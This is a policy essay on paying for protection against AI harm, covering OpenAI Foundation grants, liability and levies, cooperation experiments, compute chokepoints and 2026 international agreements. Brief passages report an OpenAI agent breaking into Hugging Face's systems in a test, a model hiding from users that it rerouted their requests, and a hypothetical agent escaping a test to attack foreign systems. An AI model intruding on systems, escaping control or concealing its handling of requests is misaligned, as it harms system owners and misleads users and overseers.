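More than 400 people and organisations responded to OpenAI's call for policy grants, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The winners include a São Paulo public hospital that will test an AI system for organising patient information. The cash grants average about $71,000 per project, which is enough to fund a study or a prototype but not a working defence.

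The billion-dollar offer is much larger, but The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* points out that it is subsidised access rather than a grant fund. OpenAI sets the price of its own models, so if $1 worth of access costs the company 40 cents to serve, the $1 billion offer costs it $400 million. OpenAI also wants recipients to use the access within six months. A hospital with one technician may struggle to do that, so the training and technical support could matter more to the hospital than the models.

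The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the offer followed a July test in which an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The offer goes to American operators first and to other countries later. In May, OpenAI had offered a biodefence version of its models to vetted developers and US government partners (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). Here too, a country with few specialists and no American partner is likely to wait.

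### Who controls the Foundation

The arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. Taylor (2025) explained in *Built to benefit everyone* that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation would keep control of the business and hold shares then worth about $130 billion. Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both organisations, which share most of their other members. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts the stake at 26 per cent and notes that much of the wealth exists only on paper. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition of non-profits that monitors OpenAI, asked whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", referring to the company's chief executive.

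The Foundation has a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow. At the 2025 valuation, a law that reduced the company's value by 10 per cent would cost the Foundation $13 billion, more than half of its $25 billion pledge. An honest board could still support such a law, but the Foundation would have less money to give away.

Control of OpenAI also gives the Foundation a power that no ordinary charity has. It can press the company to delay a dangerous model, which might prevent more harm than any grant. Anyone judging the Foundation's work on resilience should therefore consider how it uses that power as well as what it donates.

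Funding and judgement are hard to keep apart at SecureBio, because another of its teams tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. The two teams have separate leaders and budgets, the grant can pay only for detection, and it places no limits on what SecureBio publishes. In April, while the application was pending, the testing team published an assessment that documented serious weaknesses in GPT-5.5's safeguards. This is good evidence of independence in one case. But OpenAI also pays for some of the tests, and evaluators depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models, so evaluators have several reasons to avoid offending these companies.

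### Public money for the same work

*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government is putting £100 million into a new laboratory, while the two companies are contributing up to £200 million in credits and access to models. Taxpayers are providing the cash, which can pay for staff and buildings. The companies' contribution has up to twice the stated value, but credits can't be spent on salaries.

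The £100 million is also far more than the AI Security Institute's seed grants of up to £4 million. A minister has to answer to Parliament for the money, and auditors can examine how the laboratory spends it. But voters in other countries have no say in the laboratory's priorities or the Foundation's.

Companies and charities can also pool their money so that no single donor picks the recipients. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes one such fund, which gave more than $5 million to 11 projects. Pooling makes it harder for one company to direct grants to its friends, though the donors may still share an interest in not funding research that supports strict regulation.

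### What disaster researchers object to

The sociologist Kathleen Tierney, who saw an earlier wave of spending on resilience after Hurricane Katrina, objects in *Resilience and the Neoliberal Project* (2015) that talk of resilience often treats disruption as inevitable. If nobody can change the causes of a danger, people can only adapt, and those who fail seem to have themselves to blame. She also argues that stressing everyone's responsibility for preparing can play down the state's duty to protect its citizens.

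One of Tierney's examples is 100 Resilient Cities, a programme that the Rockefeller Foundation started in 2013. It paid for a "chief resilience officer" in each city, but only for a limited time and without money for staff. Most of the partners that offered tools to the cities were private companies, including Cisco, Microsoft and Palantir. Tierney asks why a worldwide programme could find so few partners in poorer countries.

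New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina is a harsher example. Louisiana hired a consulting firm, ICF International, to run Road Home, its aid programme for homeowners. Applicants had to prove their claims with extensive paperwork and give fingerprints. Five years after the storm, only 55 per cent of nearly 230,000 applicant households had received help.

Tierney accepts that societies need stronger protection, and she doesn't reject resilience itself. Her evidence is better on who gained from these programmes than on why they failed. Public agencies ran the aid in Houston after Hurricane Harvey, but its rules still favoured people with good credit and the right documents, and keeping contractors out would not have fixed those rules.

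In October 2026, the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation announced a $50 million partnership, open to applicants worldwide, to help cities improve public services with AI (*Rockefeller Foundation, OpenAI Foundation Announce $50 Million Partnership*). Tierney's criticism suggests checking whether cities can choose tools from other companies, whether the money covers staff, and who pays when it runs out.

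### Does philanthropy replace other obligations?

Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* in March that the resilience programme would address challenges that "inevitably arise from more capable AI". Tierney worries about this kind of language. Unlike a hurricane, a model is released because a company decides to release it, and Taylor chairs the boards of both the company and the charity. However, in Tierney's examples the people exposed to disasters usually bore most of the cost, whereas here the owner of a company that creates risks is paying for some of the protection. Whether that adds to the company's responsibilities depends on what happens to its other responsibilities.

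#### Liability

In April 2026, a few weeks after Taylor's announcement, reports emerged that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill to limit lawsuits over catastrophes. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) explains that the bill would protect a developer that had published its safety and transparency reports, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Victims of such a developer's ordinary carelessness would have no claim against it.

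Fortune (2026) reported that experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill that would require public safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for serious harm to children.

Nothing suggests that the Foundation made its grants to win support for the Illinois bill. But the grants and the bill together would leave victims in a weaker position than liability alone would, because they can insist on compensation if they have a legal claim, but depend on the donor's priorities if they need a grant.

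#### Taxes and regulation

OpenAI doesn't present its giving as a replacement for government action. It has called for public research funding, targeted regulation and the national wealth fund, and it says technology companies should not make these choices alone. Its support for the Illinois bill suggests otherwise, and the laws it backs are better evidence of its position than its general statements.

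#### Limits on release

Better defences could also encourage a company to release more dangerous models. Suppose two groups of equal size would each suffer 100 units of harm from a new model. Grants halve the harm in the first group, so the total falls from 200 to 150. The company then feels safe releasing a model that is a third more dangerous.

| | First group | Second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
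| No grants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Grants, same model | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Grants, more dangerous model | 67 | 133 | 200 |

The total is back to its original level, but the group without grants is worse off than before. The effect is probably small for now, because competition for customers affects release dates far more than a $17.2 million grant does. It would become more serious if companies started citing such spending as a reason to loosen their safeguards.

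### Reasons to take the money anyway

A hospital needs working backups no matter who made the model used to attack it. Many of the criminals that autumn used open-weight models, and a lawsuit in Illinois would do little against a foreign developer or an anonymous group that had removed the safeguards. Even if OpenAI stopped releasing models tomorrow, other companies' models would keep improving, so defences built now would still be useful.

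Governments have also been slow, as NIST's shortage of money for DNA screening shows. A charity can pay for an untested idea without waiting for a budget vote, and SecureBio hopes its project will show governments what a larger system would cost. Funding such pilots is probably the best use of philanthropy here, provided a government is willing to take over those that succeed.

These are strong reasons to accept the grants, but they don't support the liability shield. A factory owner who donates a fire engine should still have to pay for a fire he carelessly starts.

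### Ways to pay

| Method | Who bears the cost | Who sets priorities | Who may miss out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Donors, and the public through tax relief | The donor's board | Anyone outside its interests |
| General taxation | Taxpayers | Elected governments | People in other countries |
| Levy on developers | Developers, and customers through higher prices | Whoever the law puts in charge of the fund | People in countries without such a law |
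| Liability | Developers and their insurers | Courts, and victims who sue | Victims who can't prove the cause or afford a lawyer |
| Private purchase | The buyer | The buyer | Anyone who can't pay |

Liability is the only one of these that directly gives a developer a reason to make a safer model. But the incentive is limited, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster has probability p and causes harm H, and the company's assets are A, its expected bill is

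p × min(H, A).

Suppose an AI release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and the company has $10 billion in assets. Society's expected loss is $100 million, but the company's is only $10 million, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers were willing to cover such large losses.

Liability also tends to direct protection towards the rich. Courts usually measure losses by property and earnings, so a company trying to reduce its expected payouts would protect a wealthy city before a poor one, even if people in the poor city would suffer more.

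A levy doesn't require victims to prove who harmed them. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, the United States taxed oil a few cents a barrel to help pay for clean-up when a polluter couldn't or wouldn't. If AI companies in some country sold $200 billion of services a year, a levy of 0.5 per cent would raise $1 billion, about as much as the Foundation plans to spend in a year on all its programmes. The law could reserve part of the money for low-capacity organisations, so that this funding wouldn't depend on a donor's continued interest. But a tax on sales would miss free open-weight models, and developers would lobby over how the fund spent the money.

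The fairest combination seems to be liability for careless developers and a levy that pays for a basic level of security. This is also closer to Zaremba's examples than philanthropy is. General taxation would still have to cover dangers that no developer caused, such as natural pandemics.

### Resilience as a national advantage

Governments may also pay for resilience because they want to beat other countries. Brian Jackson makes this case in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, because nobody can foresee every way small faults will combine. Jackson expects AI agents to make such systems even more complicated.

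If accidents are common, the country that develops the most powerful AI first may not gain the most from it. What counts is the benefit left after paying for accidents, misuse and disruption, added up over many years. Suppose two countries each gain $100 billion a year from advanced AI. The first starts immediately but loses $40 billion a year to damage, so it keeps $60 billion. The second starts two years later but loses only $20 billion, so it keeps $80 billion. After t years, their total gains in billions are

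60t and 80(t − 2).

The totals are equal after eight years, at $480 billion each, and the slower but more resilient country is ahead from then on. These numbers are invented, and the result would not hold if the first mover could stop others from catching up. But the argument gives even a finance ministry that cares little about fairness a reason to fund backups and emergency plans.

Jackson explicitly sets aside who gains and who pays within a country. Even in his best scenario, some people could receive the benefits while others suffer the accidents. A government that followed only his argument would protect ports, banks and power stations before a rural clinic, because their failure would cost the economy more.

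A government competing with a rival would also favour its own citizens. It gains nothing from helping the rival recover, and little from protecting a poor country it barely trades with. It does have a reason to help suppliers and allies, because AI incidents can spread across borders, and Jackson thinks resilience matters more when they can. A government might therefore pay to secure a foreign chip factory or a shared payment network but give nothing to a hospital in the same city.

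## What unequal protection does to legitimacy and cooperation

A government that leaves a foreign hospital unprotected may still need its help. The hospital's doctors could be the first to see a new virus, and its technicians could have evidence of a cyberattack that is about to spread. They may be less willing to share what they know if they think the wider arrangement treats them unfairly.

### Fair procedure and good results

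An arrangement is legitimate when the people who live under it accept it as rightful. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from how people reach a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from what the decision delivers. An arrangement can have either without the other. If WHO had drawn lots for the first Covid-19 vaccines, the procedure would have been even-handed, but many doses would have gone to places with few old people. Project Glasswing may have given a phone user in Lagos safer software, but she had no say in how Anthropic chose its partners.

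People care about being treated fairly even when they lose. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts. Their view of these institutions depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted. The balance could be different after a disaster, because a family that has lost its house may care more about the outcome than someone contesting a parking fine would.

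An episode in June 2026 suggests that the same holds for AI. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the model passed questions on some risky subjects to a weaker model and told the user. It also passed on requests about distillation, the training of a smaller model on a stronger one's answers, but without telling the user. Stimson Center reports that AI researchers saw this as deliberately misleading. Two days after the release, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Researchers still couldn't use the stronger model for this work, but they could now see the rule and contest it.

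### Relief and trust in government

Voters reward governments that help them after a disaster. The River Elbe flooded parts of Germany in August 2002, a few weeks before a national election, and the government responded with quick and generous aid. Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011), in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, estimated that the aid raised the governing party's vote share by 7 percentage points in the flooded areas. About a quarter of that gain remained in 2005, and none remained by 2009.

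Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, although a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Politicians therefore have a stronger electoral incentive to fund relief than prevention. This is a poor sign for most defences against AI harm, because voters are unlikely to notice the harm they prevent.

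Both studies measured votes rather than trust, and compared people who got more help with people who got less. They did not test whether help that people consider *unfair* does lasting damage. Polls taken after Hurricane Katrina come closer. The Pew Research Center found in September 2005 that 66 per cent of black Americans thought the government would have responded faster if most of the victims had been white, while 77 per cent of white Americans thought it would have made no difference. The two groups saw the legitimacy of the same relief effort very differently, but a single poll can't show how much of the distrust existed before the storm.

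Researchers could test this better by interviewing the same people before and after a disaster and matching their answers to records of who applied for aid and who was refused. Houston would have suited such a study because flood depth there had little to do with income or race. It is reasonable to believe that unfair relief lowers trust, but without a study like this, the size of the effect is unknown.

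### When people can buy their own protection

Laboratory experiments offer firmer evidence on cooperation. When a flood threatens a village, the villagers can build one dam together, or each household can build a wall around its own house. Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, turned this choice into a game for 160 participants in groups of four.

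Each player got 100 points over ten rounds and could put them towards the dam or a private wall, or keep them. If the group put 160 points into the dam, all four players kept their remaining points. A player who built a wall kept her remaining points whatever the others did. Without the dam, anyone who had no wall lost everything.

An equal share of the dam cost 40 points. When a wall cost 80, 80 per cent of players were safe behind a dam, but 99 per cent built walls when a wall also cost 40. Building walls at that price was sensible, since a wall was just as cheap as a share of the dam and carried no risk that others would fail to pay. But groups typically chose the dam only when a wall cost more than 1.7 times an equal share of it. A typical group still built walls at a price of 60, even though four walls cost 240 points, 80 more than the dam.

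Selfishness doesn't seem to explain this. Players who were more generous in a separate test gave more to the dam, but they were no less likely to put points into a wall. Some may have feared that others wouldn't contribute, and some may have liked being independent. Gross and De Dreu could not tell these motives apart.

In a second version, players could pay to fine one another. They built the dam more often, but the most generous contributors and the wall-builders kept fining each other, and groups ended up poorer overall.

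Players in that study all had the same resources. For *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020) recruited 200 people, again in groups of four, and made half of the groups unequal. Every player in the equal groups had 90 points per round, while in the unequal groups two players had 120 and two had 60. Shared protection cost 180 points, and the price of private protection varied.

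| | Equal groups | Unequal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shared protection achieved, no private option | About 78% | About 78% |
| Shared protection achieved, private option costs 45 | 0% | 26% |
| Players who bought private protection at 45 | 93% | 55% |
| Players with no protection at that price | 7% | At least 19% |

The last row follows from the two above it. Inequality alone did no harm, since unequal groups did as well as equal ones when nobody could buy private protection. Once people could buy it, cooperation fell in both. It fell less in the unequal groups because the poorer players still needed shared protection and some richer ones helped pay for it. But more people in those groups ended up with nothing, and the wealth gap grew as private protection got cheaper.

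Richer players also used their way out as a threat. When poorer players gave less, the richer ones withdrew their support, and the poorer ones then gave more. Gross and colleagues let each group vote on handing its decision to an outsider. Among poorer players 51 per cent voted in favour, compared with 37 per cent of richer ones, and groups got a majority only 30 per cent of the time. The 61 outsiders would have narrowed the gap between richer and poorer players considerably. The richer players, who needed an outsider least, were in roughly the position of a powerful state facing a proposal for international oversight.

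### Unequal groups that succeed

Climate researchers use a similar game without the private option. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) put 240 students at a German university into groups of six. Each player started with €40, and the group had to contribute €120 over ten rounds. If it fell short, its members had a 50 per cent chance of losing everything they had left.

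A computer made the contributions for the first three rounds. In unequal groups, it took €12 from each of three players and nothing from the other three, so some players had €28 when they began making their own choices and others had €40. Five of ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of ten unequal ones did. When players could announce how much they planned to give, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal ones reached it. The announcements weren't binding, but players mostly kept to them.

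Those numbers are small, and if inequality made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap of five to two or wider in that direction about one time in six. The behaviour within the groups is more convincing. In the first round in which they chose how much to give, richer players gave an average of €3.17 in the unequal groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in those that failed. Poorer players were unwilling to make up for rich players who gave less. Rich and poor players also disagreed about fairness, with 90 per cent of the poor but only 62 per cent of the rich agreeing that rich players should give more.

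Other experiments had more encouraging results. In *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2023), 240 adults played an online game in which two members of each group had £20 and two had £10. Between 75 and 90 per cent of groups succeeded, depending on how the players had got their money. Richer players gave more money but a smaller share of what they had (47.6 per cent, compared with 62.3 per cent for poorer players). Beforehand, participants had on average thought it fair for the poor to give about 40 per cent. The groups succeeded largely because the poor gave well above that, and successful groups ended up more unequal than failed ones. The study had no equal groups for comparison, so it can't show whether inequality made success harder. But it does show that a group can avert a disaster through an arrangement that treats its poorer members badly.

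In *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019) found that, contrary to the usual view, groups whose members stood to lose different amounts averted the catastrophe more often than groups whose members were all alike. This may be because the players with the most to lose took the lead.

Cooperation seems to depend on who faces the greater danger. In a climate game where the poorer players were also more at risk, cooperation collapsed because richer players invested proportionally less when they were safer. This combination most resembles protection against AI harm, since rich countries generally have both more money and better defences. Correcting the inequality afterwards may not be enough to restore cooperation. In one set of games, groups that started unequal cooperated no better after the experimenters gave everyone the same resources.

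*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that messages about players' mood and expectations improved results even in culturally mixed groups, but had no effect on determined free riders.

### From students to states

Tavoni and colleagues warn against reading too much into their game. The students who played it knew exactly how much they had to contribute and what would happen if they didn't, so a player who could see that the group was €10 short had a strong reason to add €10. No government knows how much restraint on AI would prevent a catastrophe, which gives a finance minister good reason to wait.

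Some differences make cooperation easier for states than for anonymous students playing for a few euros. States have dealt with each other for decades. They can trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another, such as access to models in exchange for minerals, and they can sign treaties with inspections.

The games also leave out who causes the danger. Nobody in the village causes the flood, but the countries best able to protect themselves from AI include the two that build the most powerful models. A joint limit would therefore restrict those two far more than anyone else. If the United States refuses to limit its AI companies, it could be because it feels safe, or just as well because it has the most to give up.

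The experiments are therefore better evidence about motives than about outcomes. They show that people leave a shared scheme once they have the means to, even when leaving makes them somewhat worse off, and that early generosity from the rich can keep the others in. Governments probably share these habits to some degree, but evidence about governments is needed to tell how strongly the habits affect a treaty.

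### Chokepoints and satellites

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe how a government can gain power over countries that depend on a service it controls. People prefer to use the network that everyone else uses, so traffic concentrates in a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can order it to cut off an opponent (the "chokepoint effect") or use it to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Iran experienced the chokepoint effect in 2012, when the company that carries payment messages between the world's banks disconnected many Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

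Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to AI. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. The June 2026 order against foreign users closed a chokepoint. Surveillance is a less visible danger, because a ministry that sends its security logs to a foreign model also reveals its weaknesses to a foreign company.

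Coercion of this kind encourages people to look for alternatives. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its satellite navigation system, GPS, less accurate than the military one. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. China then built BeiDou, Europe built Galileo and Russia revived GLONASS, together spending tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Europe did this despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a promise of access from the country in control is never completely believable.

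Russia and China wanted navigation for their own armed forces and would probably have built it whatever Washington promised, so Galileo is the only one of the three from which we can learn much about allies. The duplication was also partly useful, because an ordinary phone now uses several of these systems at once, which makes it more accurate and less dependent on any one government.

Copying GPS was also easier than copying frontier AI would be. A navigation satellite that was good enough in 2000 was still useful in 2010, but the cost of training a leading AI model has multiplied by about 2.4 every year since 2016. If that trend continued while a country spent three years building what it needed to match today's best model, the leaders' training costs would grow almost fourteenfold (2.4³). Growth may now be slowing, but the country would still be behind.

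### What a dependent country can do

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most countries not to try to match the leaders. They recommend several layers of protection, so that losing access to a foreign model would weaken a country's defences without removing them.

| Layer | What the country does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access | Seeks published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies | The producer can break its word |
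| Several suppliers | Uses two, ideally from different producer countries, plus an open-weight model | Costs more and needs regular rehearsal |
| Computing at home | Runs models for government and essential services on its own machines | The chips are still imported |
| Pooling | Shares computing centres with neighbours | Members must agree who goes first |
| Skills and basic security | Trains specialists, installs updates, limits access to systems | Specialists emigrate |

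A poor country should probably start with the bottom row. Woodward and Rogoyski think that spending on basic security in essential services almost certainly buys more protection today than spending on training models. A foreign government also can't withdraw that security.

Richer countries have struggled to become independent in AI. In an index by the Center for a New American Security, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70 per cent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The European Union plans four or five large computing centres with about 100,000 chips each, but all five together would have fewer chips than a single site that the American company SpaceXAI already runs. Britain's main public AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts of power, while a cluster for training a frontier model draws at least 25 times as much.

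Bargaining may offer more, because American AI companies also depend on other countries. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. American AI companies also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. A country with nothing similar to withhold has much less to bargain with, so the top layer of the strategy is weakest for the countries that need it most.

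Woodward and Rogoyski argue that controls which eventually fail can still do harm for months or years, and that governments tend to reuse a power once they have tried it. This is their answer to critics who could call such concerns an overreaction because access came back within weeks and open models will spread whatever Washington does. The second point is stronger because American officials were approving another company's customers before the month ended.

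#### Pooling among middle powers

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that earlier cyber crises show that middle powers, countries with some international influence but no frontier AI company of their own, are stronger when they work together. In its July article on the American restrictions, Chatham House suggested that they use the UN's new dialogue on AI governance to organise regional cooperation, so they can build AI with limited resources and prepare for a shared crisis. It warned that keeping foreign AI safety institutes away from the best models would also leave the United States less ready for a global emergency, because fewer people would be able to study the danger.

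Ten countries with $30 million each could together afford a $300 million computing centre that none could buy alone. But if they all needed it in the same week, they would have to queue, as the autumn's victims did for response firms. Members should therefore agree on the order before an attack, while none of them knows who will need it first. Things that don't run out, such as test results, warnings and adapted models, would be easier to pool.

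### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Allies first tried to regain access. After the G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June, an EU delegation went to the United States to settle the scope of a technology dialogue that would include frontier models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported in early July that the EU refused to negotiate over its own laws, and that the United Arab Emirates wanted partners to help shape the controls instead of having them imposed. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

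The week before, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure minerals and supply chains for AI. They were helping the United States get what it needed while it was still restricting their access to what they needed. An executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to join in where they could and "build around what we can't". Europe took a similar approach with Galileo, on a larger budget. The Stimson Center expects some countries to turn to Chinese models instead.

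The United States and China made their own arrangements. After a summit in September, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to Voice of America, the US Treasury secretary described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement included it.

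A smaller group of six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera.

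| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it offers | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted-partner talks | The United States and some allies | Possible access to restricted models | Countries without an invitation |
| US–China incident channel | Two governments | A way to discuss AI incidents | Every other government |
| Paris Call | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Testing and alerts | The United States, China, Google and Meta, among others |
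| UN appeal | Addressed to all countries | A framework, if they agree on one | Nobody, but nobody is bound |

The arrangements with the most powerful members have the fewest members. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into systems in China and Brazil. The incident channel lets Washington tell Beijing, but it does not help Brazil. The Paris Call's alerts were meant for this kind of case and could work if the company responsible had signed, but neither of the two governments that know most about frontier models has promised to contribute.

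The UN's appeal has the strongest procedural claim to legitimacy because every country would have a voice, but it has delivered nothing yet. Most of the world had no part in designing the incident channel, even though it could prevent a war. Poorer countries have reason to be wary when asked to trust such arrangements, as they already are in the dispute over pathogen samples.

### Do well-protected states lose interest in joint limits?

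A state with good defences might stop caring about joint limits on AI, like the player with a wall who gives nothing to the dam. Or it might be more willing to cooperate, because it has less to fear if its partners cheat. *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* describes a similar split in research on individuals, with some evidence that wealth makes people self-reliant and some that it makes them generous.

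A simple calculation shows when each prediction should hold. Let G be the harm that a joint limit would spare a state with no defences, and a the share of that harm its own defences would stop anyway. Let k be the benefits it gives up by accepting the limit. A rival cheats with probability q, which would cost an undefended state L, and the state's defences stop a share b of that loss. The state gains from the limit if

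(1 − a)G > k + q(1 − b)L.

If G and L are 100, k is 20 and q is one half, a state with no defences expects to gain 100 from the limit and lose 70, so it should agree. If its defences stop 80 per cent of both kinds of harm, it expects to gain 20 and lose 30, so it should refuse, as the wall-builder reasons. But if its defences stop 80 per cent of the harm from a cheating rival and only 20 per cent of the shared danger, it expects to gain 80 and lose 30, which gives it more reason to agree than it had with no defences. If the rival cheats nine times in ten, the undefended state should refuse, because it expects to gain 100 and lose 110, while the state with stronger defences against cheating should still agree, because it expects to gain 80 and lose 38.

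The purpose of the defences therefore matters. Secure military networks protect a state from a rival that breaks its promises, but do little against an engineered virus or an AI system that nobody controls. A state defended this way could be a good treaty partner. A state with excellent hospitals, vaccine factories and civilian cyber defence might lose interest in joint limits because it would expect to get through most disasters on its own. Both predictions assume that governments judge their defences correctly, and the autumn's break-ins suggest that many had been too confident.

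A state's defences also affect how others behave, and can make agreements harder to reach. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, partly because each feared that a well-protected rival would be less afraid to attack. Talks on deep cuts in nuclear weapons broke down in Reykjavik in 1986, largely over Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The two countries still signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles in 1987, even though Reagan had not given up the plan.

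The events of 2026 fit either prediction. The United States and China stayed out of the Paris Call, as the first suggests, but opened an incident channel, as the second suggests. The Paris Call's best-known state signatories, France and Canada, are less protected, but they also have less to lose from limits on frontier models because they build few or none. Protection and AI power are so closely correlated that comparing countries at one point in time can't separate their effects.

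Better evidence would come from following the same countries as their defences change. Project Glasswing offers one opportunity, since organisations in about 15 countries got access to a powerful defensive model in June 2026 and those in similar countries did not. Researchers could compare the two groups of governments' votes and proposals on AI limits before and after access was granted. The countries that gained access should have become less keen on binding rules if protection weakens interest in cooperation, or more willing to accept inspections if security makes cooperation less risky. This comparison alone wouldn't settle the matter, because Anthropic didn't choose the countries at random and the June order interrupted their access.

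The commitments would also have to involve a real sacrifice, such as letting foreign inspectors into a data centre or delaying a profitable model, because any government can sign a declaration that sets no deadlines. An experiment could help too, if it gave players defences that sometimes fail and partners who sometimes cheat, and varied the two separately. Until somebody does such work, the first prediction has more support, because players in existing experiments left the shared scheme when they had the means to. But the defences in those games never failed, and no country has a defence against AI harm that reliable.
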